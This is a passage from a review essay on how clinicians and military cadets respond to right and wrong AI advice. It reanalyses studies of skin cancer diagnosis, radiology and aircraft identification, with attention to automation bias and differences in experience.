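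Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026) report a much larger contrast between novices and experts in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of 37 earlier reviews. They write that AI assistance raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% but lowered their specificity by 6.3 points. Expert dermatologists' sensitivity rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%, with no loss of specificity. If so, generalists with AI find more cancers but raise more false alarms, whereas Krakowski and colleagues found that non-dermatologists raised fewer.

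These figures probably do not describe assisted clinicians. If they did, a generalist with AI would find more cancers than an expert dermatologist with AI, which is hard to believe. They appear to come from Salinas and colleagues (2024), whose *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* compared AI working alone with unaided clinicians. In that case, the 92.5% sensitivity and the lower specificity are both the AI's. They would indicate how much sensitivity generalists could gain, and how many false alarms would result, if they always adopted the AI's answer, but they would not be evidence of what generalists do with advice.

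### Trainee doctors with real patients

The best evidence from a working clinic is a randomised trial at a large hospital in Seoul, which Han and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms*. According to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026), it is still the only randomised trial of AI support for diagnosing skin tumours.

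The doctors in the trial were four interns in their first year after qualifying and four first-year dermatology residents. One of the investigators describes the procedure in a doctoral thesis, Kim's *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis* (2022). It ran as follows:

1. An adult came to the dermatology department with a lesion that the patient or a doctor suspected was cancer. Chance decided whether the trainee would have AI advice for that patient.
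2. The trainee asked about the patient's history, examined and photographed the lesion, and recorded up to three diagnoses. The rules of the trial did not allow dermoscopy.
3. If the patient was in the AI group, the trainee uploaded one to three photographs with the patient's age and sex. The AI returned five possible diagnoses and a malignancy score from 0 to 100, and the trainee could revise the list.
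4. The researchers compared the trainee's diagnoses with the biopsy result, which they had for 524 of the 576 lesions. The other 52 looked so clearly benign to the attending dermatologists that nobody removed them, and the dermatologists' diagnosis counted as correct.

The trainee's leading diagnosis was right for 53.9% of lesions with AI and 43.8% without it. The whole improvement came from the interns, who were right 54.7% of the time with AI and 30.7% without it. The residents did not improve significantly, and the published totals imply that they were right about 53% of the time with AI and 56% without it. Chance could shift that difference by about 12 points in either direction, so the AI may have helped the residents modestly, harmed them or had no effect.

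With AI, doctors with almost no dermatology training matched doctors in their first year of it. The pattern is the same as in the reader studies, but stronger. It is also more convincing, because the interns' 24-point advantage already accounts for any harm from the AI's ordinary mistakes.

In the trial, the trainees' accuracy dropped by 12.2% when none of the AI's three leading diagnoses was correct, which gives some idea of how large that harm was. These were natural errors on real patients. Some were unavoidable, because the AI had no training on 30 of the patients' 83 conditions and so could not have named them. Falsified advice in a reader study does not reproduce this kind of mistake.

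Kim cites a study of 340 remote consultations in which an earlier version of the same AI had trouble with conditions outside its training, which made up about one case in ten. The AI's leading diagnosis was right in 41.2% of cases, while general practitioners were right in 49.3%. The AI did about as well as dermatologists when the researchers excluded the unfamiliar conditions, but clinicians can't exclude those cases in advance.

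Eight doctors at one hospital are a narrow basis for conclusions about experience. The interns' result depends on four people, who knew when they had AI advice and may have changed how hard they worked because of it. The patients had medium skin tones, and the software might do better or worse on other skin tones.

*Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Korean study of 285 lesions, with a control group that helps to separate the effect of AI advice from that of a second look. Eleven dermatology trainees and seven interns took part, and the AI assessed patients according to whether their patient numbers were odd or even. The trainees' accuracy rose from 46.5% to 58.3% when they consulted the AI. In the control group, they looked at their photographs again without it, and accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.8%,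 a rise small enough to be due to chance. If it was real, nearly half of the 11.8-point gain with AI came from the second look, and the advice itself added about six points.

### General practitioners and radiologists who received wrong advice

In the spring of 2020, a team in London deliberately gave general practitioners wrong advice in an online test. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021) reports that 50 doctors completed it. Each doctor saw photographs of ten skin lesions, with details a patient would give, such as how long the lesion had been there and whether it bled. The doctor chose a diagnosis and a plan, such as an urgent referral or a discharge with advice on what to watch for. The doctor then saw the output of a fictitious AI and could change both answers.

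The AI's diagnosis was right for eight lesions. For the other two it called a benign lesion malignant and a malignant lesion benign.

| Lesions | AI advice | Correct diagnoses, before and after | Correct plans, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five everyday cases | Right | 73.6%, 86.8% | 82.4%, 90.0% |
| Three difficult cases | Right | 37.5%, 54.0% | 44.0%, 62.5% |
| Two misclassified cases | Wrong | 46.0%, 22.0% | 54.0%, 25.0% |

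The wrong advice led the doctors to abandon 24 of the 46 correct diagnoses they had made on the two misclassified lesions, or about half. With right advice, they corrected about half of their mistakes on everyday cases and only about a quarter on difficult ones. They seem to have followed the AI at least as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. The wrong advice did not noticeably lower their confidence.

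The effect on the doctors' plans matters more than the effect on their diagnoses. A doctor who gives a cancer the wrong name but refers the patient urgently has probably done no harm, while a doctor reassured by the AI may send the patient home. The plans became significantly less accurate for both the malignant and the benign lesion.

Micocci and colleagues counted only five of the 50 doctors as resisting the wrong diagnoses, and seven as choosing well on the plans. Five doctors is 10%, lower than the 22% of diagnoses that were still correct, probably because a doctor had to do well on both lesions to count as resistant. Those who resisted were more likely to use a dermatoscope regularly and felt more confident about skin problems. Age and recent training were only weakly related to resistance.

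This fits the idea that skill at the specific task protects people better than general professional experience does, but the evidence is slight. Only two doctors (4% of the sample) used a dermatoscope every week, and about three quarters had practised for less than five years. The doctors who resisted the misleading advice may also have been right more often at the start.

Two lesions are also far too few to represent the mistakes of a real AI. The doctors knew they were in a simulation without real patients, and may have taken less care than usual. Three of the nine researchers worked for Skin Analytics, a company that sells an AI for assessing skin lesions. But that interest is unlikely to have led them to exaggerate the harm.

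Two experiments with radiologists compared the harm at different levels of experience more directly, but their results for experts differ. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions misled very experienced readers less than others, but still cut their accuracy by almost half. Moderately experienced readers' accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, nearly as far as that of inexperienced readers, so experience seems to have helped only when readers had a great deal of it. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, found no effect on the most experienced. Their nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans, and commercial software had wrongly marked a healthy vessel in ten of them. Inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the marked spot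 in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in only seven with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for the very experienced it stayed at 19. The tasks may explain the different results, since an expert can inspect a marked vessel and dismiss it, whereas a mammogram category is an overall judgment with no single spot to check. But the aneurysm study had only three radiologists in each group, so its experts may just have been unusually careful.

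### How few clinical studies tested assisted dermatologists

The Korean trials tested trainees, and Micocci and colleagues tested general practitioners. Evidence on dermatologists who use AI on their own patients is even scarcer. In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) found eleven eligible studies that followed patients with suspected melanoma from their examination onward. Nine tested dermatologists alone and five tested AI alone, but only one gave usable figures for dermatologists with AI. Another tested dermatologists with AI but did not report their sensitivity and specificity.

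The only usable result is from a 2023 study by Winkler and colleagues, in which 22 dermatologists assessed 228 lesions, 38 of them melanomas. Without AI, their sensitivity was 84.2% and their specificity was 72.1%. With AI, their specificity rose to 83.7%. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues give the assisted sensitivity as 91.9%, but this does not fit the overall accuracy of 86.4% they also report. That accuracy means 197 correct answers, and the specificity accounts for 159 of them. The remaining 38 would be all 38 melanomas, which would make the sensitivity 100%.

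The AI alone missed seven of the 38 melanomas. If the assisted dermatologists caught all 38, none of the AI's misses led them to overlook a melanoma. Even at a sensitivity of 91.9%, they would have caught at least four of the seven. Specialists examining their own patients may therefore be harder to mislead than people looking at pictures on a website, but seven melanomas are too few to establish this.

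All the AI systems in the eleven studies were convolutional neural networks, the older type that Tschandl and colleagues used. Nine of the studies included only lesions that were pigmented or already suspicious. The evidence therefore does not show how dermatologists would respond to the mistakes of a newer system, such as PanDerm, in an ordinary clinic.

### How often current systems are wrong

The balance of benefit and harm depends on how often clinicians receive wrong advice, and test images can make an AI look more reliable than it will be in use. Anriot and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, which compared three AI models with 652 physicians working without AI advice. Each physician diagnosed 100 cases from a collection of 1,117. LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform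 AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that the researchers deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept the uneven image quality of daily practice. The physicians and models chose among nine kinds of diagnosis.

| Reader or model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Physicians with less than 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| Physicians with less than 3 years | 68.2% |
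| Physicians with more than 10 years | 74.2% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Older convolutional neural network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, with dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient information added | 66.3% |

The 68.2% figure supposedly describes the less experienced half of the scale, yet it is higher than the 65.9% average for all physicians. It can hardly include the beginners, who scored 59.1%, and probably refers to physicians with one to three years of experience. The overall average is a poor standard for judging an AI because it depends on how many beginners took the test. PanDerm's better version beat that average by six points but was still two points behind the most experienced physicians.

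PanDerm was wrong on about 28% of these cases, compared with 19% in its own reader study, and the older network was wrong on 43%. Extra information made PanDerm worse, though one would expect it to help a clinician. A beginner who accepted every answer from the better version of PanDerm would gain about 13 points, while an expert who did so would lose two. Experts could still benefit if they recognised which answers to accept, but Anriot and colleagues did not test this.

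The kind of mistake a model makes matters as much as the number of mistakes. On the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant, LaGrego reports that PanDerm had a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 82%, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%. PanDerm rarely raised a false alarm but missed about three in ten cancers, so its mistakes on this question would typically reassure a clinician falsely. The most experienced physicians had a higher sensitivity than any of the models.

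The software in use at the English specialist clinics errs in the other direction, toward false alarms. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers the first three months of referrals that DERM, Skin Analytics' AI, assessed for these clinics, starting in November 2024. Among biopsied lesions, DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of only 21%. The dermatologists, judged by their leading diagnosis, had a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 61%. DERM's specificity across all referrals was probably much higher, because clinicians had discharged many harmless lesions without a biopsy.

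The dermatologists could see DERM's label when they examined the patient, so their results are a rough test of whether natural errors mislead specialists. DERM gave the correct exact diagnosis for 91 of 318 biopsied lesions, and the dermatologists gave it for 196. Even if the dermatologists were right on all 91 lesions that DERM got right, they were also right on at least 105 (46%) of the 227 that it got wrong.

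That is a minimum, and it shows that the specialists often overruled or ignored the label. Nobody recorded what they would have diagnosed without it, so the number of their remaining mistakes that it caused is unknown. They may also have learned to read "melanoma" as a request for a closer look, because the software errs on the side of caution when it applies the label. A general practitioner or a new trainee might take the word literally.

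DERM's few misses are more worrying than its many false alarms. Dermatologists reviewed images of 311 lesions for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis, then decided whether each patient needed an appointment. Four lesions that DERM had classed as benign were cancers, one a squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. The reviewers did not follow the benign label, and the patients had biopsies. Among patients who went straight to an appointment, three lesions that DERM had labelled actinic keratoses were also cancers, including an invasive melanoma. A clinic that gave actinic keratoses low priority could have delayed these patients' treatment.

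The clinic's researchers worry that so many inexact diagnoses could bias the dermatologists who see them. They suggest that the software display only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign", which would keep its high sensitivity and remove most of the misleading detail. This change would be worth testing first, because broader labels might also be less helpful. Readers in the 2020 experiment gained nothing from a bare malignancy score.

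## An experiment in which physicians mostly resisted wrong suggestions

Wrong advice misled many of the general practitioners and radiologists in the experiments above. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reported a more reassuring result. Its participants came from 39 countries and included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. They diagnosed photographs of skin disease, then saw a single suggestion from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy barely fell. However, few of their first answers were right, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

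### Photographs of rashes and free-text answers

Only one of the eight main conditions in this study is a cancer. It is cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of white blood cells in the skin, which can look like an inflammatory condition, as MIT News points out. The other seven are atopic dermatitis (eczema), Lyme disease, secondary syphilis, lichen planus, pityriasis rosea, pityriasis rubra pilaris and dermatomyositis. The study's 364 photographs covered 46 diseases, but 78% of the photographs showed one of the eight main conditions. Most of the photographs came from textbooks, online atlases and search engines. Dermatologists confirmed the diagnoses by looking at the pictures, which is normal for rashes but less certain than a biopsy.

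For each photograph, the test ran as follows:

1. The physician typed up to three diagnoses, with the most likely one first. The website could complete a disease name from a list of 445 but offered no menu of answers.
2. If the AI's diagnosis differed from the physician's, the website displayed it as one disease name.
3. The physician could ignore the suggestion, add it to the list, or make it the leading diagnosis.
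4. The website revealed the correct diagnosis and the most common wrong one.

Groh and colleagues based their main results on the first ten images from each of the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians who had completed ten images and had recognised an easy picture of acne at the start.

The task was very hard. On the eight main conditions, the leading diagnosis was right in 27% of the dermatologists' first answers and 13% of the primary care physicians'. Readers in the 2020 experiment started at 63.6% accuracy, but they chose from seven diagnoses. The physicians here had one photograph, no information about the patient and no list of likely answers.

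### A real AI and an artificially improved one

Each physician received suggestions from one of two versions of the AI, chosen at random. One was an ordinary neural network that sorted images into the eight main conditions and "other". It was right on 47% of all the images and on about 57% of those that showed a main condition. The researchers made the better version by changing a random 65% of the network's wrong answers to right ones, which raised its accuracy to 84%, because they wanted to anticipate how physicians would respond to future systems. They told the physicians that the AI was not perfectly accurate, but not how accurate it was.

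Some of the wrong suggestions were arbitrary, because the website displayed a random choice from 36 less common diseases whenever the network's output was "other". Even a correct "other" therefore nearly always led to a wrong suggestion. Physicians can probably dismiss a randomly chosen disease more easily than a mistake based on how the rash looks.

### Equal gains in points, unequal relative gains

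With the weaker AI, the accuracy of both groups' leading diagnoses rose by nine percentage points on the eight main conditions. Whether the less specialised physicians gained more depends on whether the improvement is divided by their starting accuracy, which gives the relative gain, or by their starting error rate, which gives the share of errors corrected. The table also shows how often the right diagnosis was anywhere on the physician's list.

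| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading diagnosis right, before and after** | 27%, 36% | 13%, 22% |
| Gain in points | 9 | 9 |
| Relative gain | 33% | 69% |
| Share of errors corrected | 12% | 10% |
| **Right diagnosis on the list, before and after** | 37%, 60% | 17%, 47% |
| Gain in points | 23 | 30 |
| Relative gain | 62% | 176% |
| Share of errors corrected | 37% | 36% |

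The primary care physicians had a much larger relative gain, mainly because their initial accuracy was so low. A physician who improved from 1% to 2% would have a relative gain of 100% and still be wrong about almost every patient. The gain in percentage points is a better measure of the benefit to patients, and for the leading diagnosis it was nine extra correct answers per hundred cases in both groups.

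The primary care physicians did gain more points on the full list. Yet the two groups corrected almost the same share of their errors, so the primary care physicians seem to have gained more because they had missed more, not because they made better use of the AI. (The final list could hold four diagnoses and the first only three, but this hardly matters. When Groh and colleagues let the suggestion replace the third diagnosis, the final figures were 59% and 46%.)

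The claim that novices gain most therefore needs qualification. In the 2020 experiment and the PanDerm test, the AI was about as accurate as the best readers, so they had little to gain from it. On this task the network was right far more often than either group, partly because it had only nine possible answers, so even dermatologists could improve a lot. The primary care physicians were also not novices in the sense of the 2020 study. They lacked specialist training, but two thirds of all the participants had practised medicine for at least ten years.

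Whether primary care physicians with AI could match dermatologists without it also depended on which version of the AI they used. They were five points less accurate than the dermatologists with the weaker version and four points more accurate with the improved one.

The lymphoma result is the most relevant to cancer. Dermatologists identified 18% of lymphoma cases without help, 26% with the weaker AI and still only 31% with the improved one. Their specificity stayed at about 99%.

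### Why a loss of 1.2 points understates the harm

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell by 1.2 points in each group, but neither fall was statistically significant. Physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with the wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of observations.

The small loss in accuracy is some cause for concern even though it was not statistically significant. On these images, a physician could either keep the leading diagnosis or replace it with a wrong one, so accuracy could not rise. The loss therefore consists of real cases in which physicians gave up a right answer.

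The 2% is also a share of all cases with a wrong suggestion, including the many in which the physician was already wrong. It can't be a share of the initially correct answers, because 2% of the dermatologists' 27% would be a loss of only about half a percentage point.

Groh and colleagues do not report what share of initially correct answers physicians lost after a wrong suggestion, but it can be estimated roughly. If physicians were right as often on these images as on the main conditions in general, dermatologists would start with 27 right answers in 100 cases with a wrong suggestion and lose between 1.2 and 2 of them, or 4% to 7%. Primary care physicians would start with 13 and lose the same number, or 9% to 15%. If the AI's mistakes fell on harder images, physicians started with fewer right answers and the true rates are higher.

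As with the gains, the groups differed despite equal changes in points. Both lost 1.2 points, but by this estimate the primary care physicians were about twice as likely as the dermatologists to abandon a right answer.

The estimate also makes the contrast with the 2020 study much smaller. The median loss from falsified advice in that study was 6.3 points, about five times the loss in this experiment. But if those readers started with about 60% of the falsified images right, they gave up roughly one right answer in ten, which is within the range estimated here for primary care physicians. The physicians in this experiment did resist wrong advice far better than the London general practitioners Micocci and colleagues tested, who abandoned about half of their correct diagnoses.

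Physicians accepted wrong suggestions more often when none of their own three diagnoses was correct. Dermatologists then made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis in 10% of cases, and primary care physicians did so in 14%. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to another did not change accuracy, but a patient could still be worse off if the new diagnosis led to a more harmful treatment or a longer delay.

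According to MIT Media Lab's *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease*, Groh explains the resistance by saying that doctors are good at ruling diseases out and will not accept one they have already excluded. The figures support this better for dermatologists than for primary care physicians. Dermatologists accepted a wrong suggestion as their leading diagnosis in an estimated 4% to 7% of cases when their own diagnosis was right and 10% when it was wrong, so they seem to have had some sense of when they were right. For primary care physicians, the rates were 9% to 15% and 14%, which may not differ.

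Physicians' responses to correct suggestions also suggest that specialist training helped them tell good advice from bad, even though it did not reduce their gains from the AI. The weaker AI was right on about 57% of the main-condition images. To gain nine points overall, dermatologists must have moved a correct suggestion into first place in roughly a quarter of the cases where they needed it, and primary care physicians in roughly a fifth. Dermatologists were therefore more than twice as likely to give first place to a correct suggestion as to a wrong one, compared with about one and a half times for primary care physicians. These figures are also estimates, and the rates for wrong suggestions cover both versions of the AI.

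Xu and colleagues offer further evidence that less skilled users are easier to mislead, but part of it is weak. They called a participant "deferential" if all of that person's correct answers were on images the AI had also got right. Deferential physicians had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. However, each physician saw only two or three images with wrong predictions, and someone with little skill would probably get those wrong without any AI, and so be counted as deferential without having deferred. The comparison of physicians with medical students, who followed the AI more, is better evidence.

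### What may have helped physicians resist

The shortage of right answers explains some of the resistance. The dermatologists still seem to have done somewhat better than the readers in 2020, and four features of the experiment could have contributed.

The best evidence concerns the effect of feedback. Physicians learned the correct diagnosis after every image, so they could soon tell how reliable the AI was. The two versions gave the same answer on 236 images, and Groh and colleagues compared how often physicians accepted those suggestions, by adding them or putting them first. Dermatologists accepted 40% from the weaker AI and 47% from the improved one, while primary care physicians accepted 54% and 61%. Since the suggestions were the same and physicians were randomly assigned to an AI, the difference must come from their experience with it on other images.

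But acceptance rose by only seven points, even though the improved AI was right almost twice as often. Physicians who learn how often an AI is right also still do not know which of its suggestions are wrong. Physicians in the experiment who came to trust the better version may have accepted more of its rare mistakes, but Groh and colleagues do not report the harm separately for the two versions. Learning how reliable the AI is would be much slower in a clinic, where a physician may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never find out whether the AI was right.

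The effect of warning physicians that the AI was imperfect is harder to assess because every physician received the warning. The 2020 readers apparently did not. A general warning may make people a little more careful, but these physicians could see within a few images that the AI made mistakes, so the warning probably added little to the effect of the feedback.

The display may have mattered more. A bare disease name lacks the persuasive high percentages shown with the falsified advice in 2020. But it also doesn't show when the AI is unsure, which could make an ordinary mistake harder to detect.

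In the later experiment by Xu and colleagues, wrong AI predictions barely reduced primary care physicians' accuracy. These physicians saw the AI's confidence as a percentage and received the correct answer only for a practice case. The loss can therefore be small even when physicians get no constant feedback and see a confidence figure. But these physicians, too, got few cases right to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall much. The result therefore does not rule out an effect of either feedback or confidence figures.

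Wrong advice does mislead clinicians in some settings. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the accompanying explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

### Adding a suggestion without replacing an answer

Finally, physicians could accept a suggestion without giving up their own answer. A half-persuaded reader in 2020 had to choose between two diagnoses, but here such a reader could add the suggestion to the bottom of the list and still get credit for a correct leading diagnosis.

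Physicians often added the AI's wrong suggestions to their lists of diagnoses, so some of its influence does not appear in the loss of 1.2 points. With the AI's suggestions, the average number of wrong diagnoses on a list rose from 1.40 to 1.58 for dermatologists and from 1.55 to 1.72 for primary care physicians, or about one extra wrong diagnosis for every six cases. Since the suggestions were wrong in roughly half of all cases, physicians probably added about a third of the wrong ones to their lists. A longer list may be harmless if it leads the physician to ask the patient another question, but it can also lead to unnecessary tests.

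Groh and colleagues also tested whether the order of the three buttons mattered. Half of the physicians saw the button for replacing the leading diagnosis at the top and the button for ignoring the suggestion at the bottom, and the others saw the reverse. The order did not noticeably change how often physicians ignored a suggestion. But when the button for replacing was at the bottom, they replaced the leading diagnosis nine percentage points less often and added the suggestion to the list nine points more often.

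This trivial change had a large effect on the leading diagnosis. When the button for replacing it was at the bottom, accuracy after advice was 12 points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary care physicians. The buttons probably do not explain all 12 points, because nine fewer replacements per hundred cases can remove at most nine correct answers. Dermatologists may have reacted more strongly than the nine suggests, since it is an average over all physicians, or those who saw this layout may have been less accurate from the start.

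Even so, the layout seems to have affected accuracy about as much as the AI's advice did. Putting the replace button first helped here because many of the suggestions were right. If the AI were usually wrong, the same layout would probably lead users to adopt more of its mistakes. The small harm in this experiment is also an average across two layouts, and a screen that only asks the user to accept or reject the AI's answer might cause more harm.

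Xu and colleagues varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. Half answered before seeing it, and the other half saw it together with the image. For this second group, the AI's output then disappeared and participants could revise their answers. The share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's prediction first with a written explanation from a language model. Among people without medical training, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The order did not affect final accuracy in either population.

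The preprint's abstract nevertheless presents worse outcomes from wrong advice as a firm effect of showing the AI first. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, is more cautious and mentions only a possible increase in anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. That caution is justified, especially because the measure of deference is so crude. But every physician in Groh and colleagues' experiment typed an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, which may also have helped protect them from wrong suggestions.

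### A wider gap between light and dark skin

Groh and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to study skin tone. Without AI, physicians' leading diagnoses were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The network was about equally accurate on both, getting 58% of the main conditions right on dark skin and 56% on light skin, so there was no obvious reason to expect its advice to widen the gap.

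The accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened by five points among primary care physicians using the weaker AI, but the researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists. Primary care physicians gained nine points on average, and about a third of the images showed dark skin, so they must have gained roughly ten or eleven points on light skin and only five or six on dark.

Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompted physicians to consider diseases they could not rule out, and that primary care physicians know less about what can be ruled out on dark skin. This would explain why primary care physicians accepted wrong suggestions, but wrong suggestions can account for little of the five-point increase in the gap. Physicians replaced a right answer with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases, which is too few to widen the gap that much unless nearly all of them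 involved dark skin, and probably too few even then. Most of the increase must come from correct suggestions that primary care physicians did not put first.

They may have been unable to recognise that the AI was right. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, often appears as a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but can be brown, black, purple or off-white on dark skin. A physician who knows only how it looks on light skin could reject the correct suggestion after looking at a photograph of it on dark skin. Years in practice do not teach physicians the difference if all their patients have light skin. Primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light when the researchers counted all three diagnoses.

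A more accurate AI may avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues, who include Groh, write that the gap narrowed among physicians who had the 84% version. In their own experiment, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time, the gap among primary care physicians fell from 4.6 points to 2.9. Neither of those gaps was statistically significant, so the narrowing could be due to chance.

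## Military cadets and civilians given wrong aircraft identifications

Much like clinicians making a diagnosis, soldiers must decide whether an aircraft, vehicle or person is friendly, hostile or neutral before opening fire. Armed forces call this combat identification. Automated systems already help with it, but *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed. Established practice had led the system's operators to rely on the automatic settings.

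In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined whether future officers resist wrong AI advice better than civilians do. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, an aircraft identification test that 702 young, university-educated civilians had taken in 2022. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the difference, but the cadets were also much better at identifying the aircraft, which could explain at least as much of the gap.

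### The aircraft test

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed them three features to compare: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit. After each round, they learned whether they had been right.

Participants then completed ten test rounds, each with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the first five, the features were partly visible, so a careful participant could still work out the answer. In the last five, one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

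After participants gave their first answer, a "team member" recommended an identification. Participants were told that the team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it was either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They saw their first answer again and could keep it or switch. In about one round in nine, they were instead told that the team could not reach them, and their first answer became final. Because participants could not reconsider without advice, the test measures errors of commission but not errors of omission.

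The experimenters made each recommendation right or wrong at random, so the advice was no more accurate than chance, however well tested the adviser was said to be. It also contradicted each participant in about half of the rounds, whatever their skill, which makes switching rates easier to compare than in the skin cancer studies.

The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the test in return for a tiny bonus mark. The civilians came from the nine-country survey that Horowitz and Kahn carried out in 2022. Kahn and colleagues selected the respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university, so both groups had an average age of about 22. They did not match the groups on sex, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians.

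Before the test, the researchers had reasons to expect either result. Officers who must decide quickly and know little about AI might rely on it too much. But cadets learn about military technology and how to use it responsibly, and they can expect to depend on such systems in combat.

### How often each group followed wrong advice

The rates that Kahn and colleagues report seem inconsistent because they cover different sets of trials. A trial is one test round completed by one participant. The last row of the table is an estimate based on their figures.

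| What the rate counts | Trials in the denominator | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any switch after advice | All trials with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switches in an average condition, such as AI advice | Apparently also all trials with advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switches to the AI's wrong answer | Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switches to the AI's wrong answer, adjusted for other differences | Easier trials with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
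| Right answers given up for the AI's wrong one | Easier trials with wrong AI advice and a right first answer | About 10% | About 23% to 35% |

The rates in the second row are about half those in the first, apparently because Kahn and colleagues divided the switches in each condition by all the trials with advice, rather than by that condition's own trials. Civilians switched at a reported rate of 12.1% for AI advice and 11.1% for human advice. These rates add up to the overall 23%, whereas both should be close to 23% if each referred only to its own trials. Comparisons between conditions still hold because the conditions were about equally common, but the true rates are roughly twice as high as reported.

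The third row shows the paper's main measure of automation bias. Civilians switched to the AI's wrong answer in 143 of 1,592 trials and cadets in 20 of 516. In about half of all these trials, the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The fourth row excludes those trials, which roughly doubles the rates. The confidence intervals in that row, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap.

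Even the fourth row understates how readily people switched to the AI's wrong answer. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right, because it agreed with anyone who was already wrong. If first answers were right as often as during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), cadets changed about 10% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and civilians changed about 35%. The civilians may have improved after practice, but even if they had become as accurate as the cadets, they would have changed 23%.

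The difference between the groups is therefore probably real, although it depends on only 20 errors by cadets. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but earlier experiments had already given serving soldiers imperfect identification aids.

### Whether the cadets were better calibrated

Good calibration means trusting a source as much as its accuracy justifies. Kahn and colleagues see a sign of it in how the cadets responded to the description of the adviser. Cadets switched at a rate of 8.5% when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. These figures would be about 17% and 9% as shares of the trials in each condition. The young civilians switched at nearly the same rate under both descriptions, 11.7% and 11.4%. In the full nine-country sample, the better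 description raised switching on AI advice by only 1.7 percentage points.

The cadets responded sensibly, because they knew nothing else about the adviser's reliability. But their response could not make their answers more accurate, since the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other. The experiment shows that cadets took a statement about testing seriously, but it does not show that their trust matched the system's accuracy. The physicians in Groh and colleagues' study could see how often their AI was right, whereas the cadets had to rely on what they were told. Relying on such a statement could be dangerous if a real system had not been tested in the conditions where soldiers use it.

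The source of the advice mattered much less. The cadets' rates were 6.5% for AI and 6.1% for a human analyst, a difference that chance could easily produce. They seem to have been reluctant to change their answers whoever advised them, rather than especially wary of machines. Much of what the paper calls automation bias may simply be people's willingness to take advice, as with the physicians, who were misled about equally by an AI and a human expert.

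The paper's figures for algorithm aversion, or rejecting correct advice, are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to do this less often than civilians, but cadets did it in 44.4% of the easier trials with AI advice and civilians in 45.1%. They treat this as evidence against their expectation, and they also conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

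Neither conclusion follows from these counts. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so a rate of 45% of all trials means that people "rejected" correct advice about nine times in ten. The rate is this high because the researchers counted correct advice as accepted only if the participant switched to it. Therefore, someone who was right from the start, saw the AI agree and kept the answer counted as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but the larger problem is that many of these people never disagreed with the AI.

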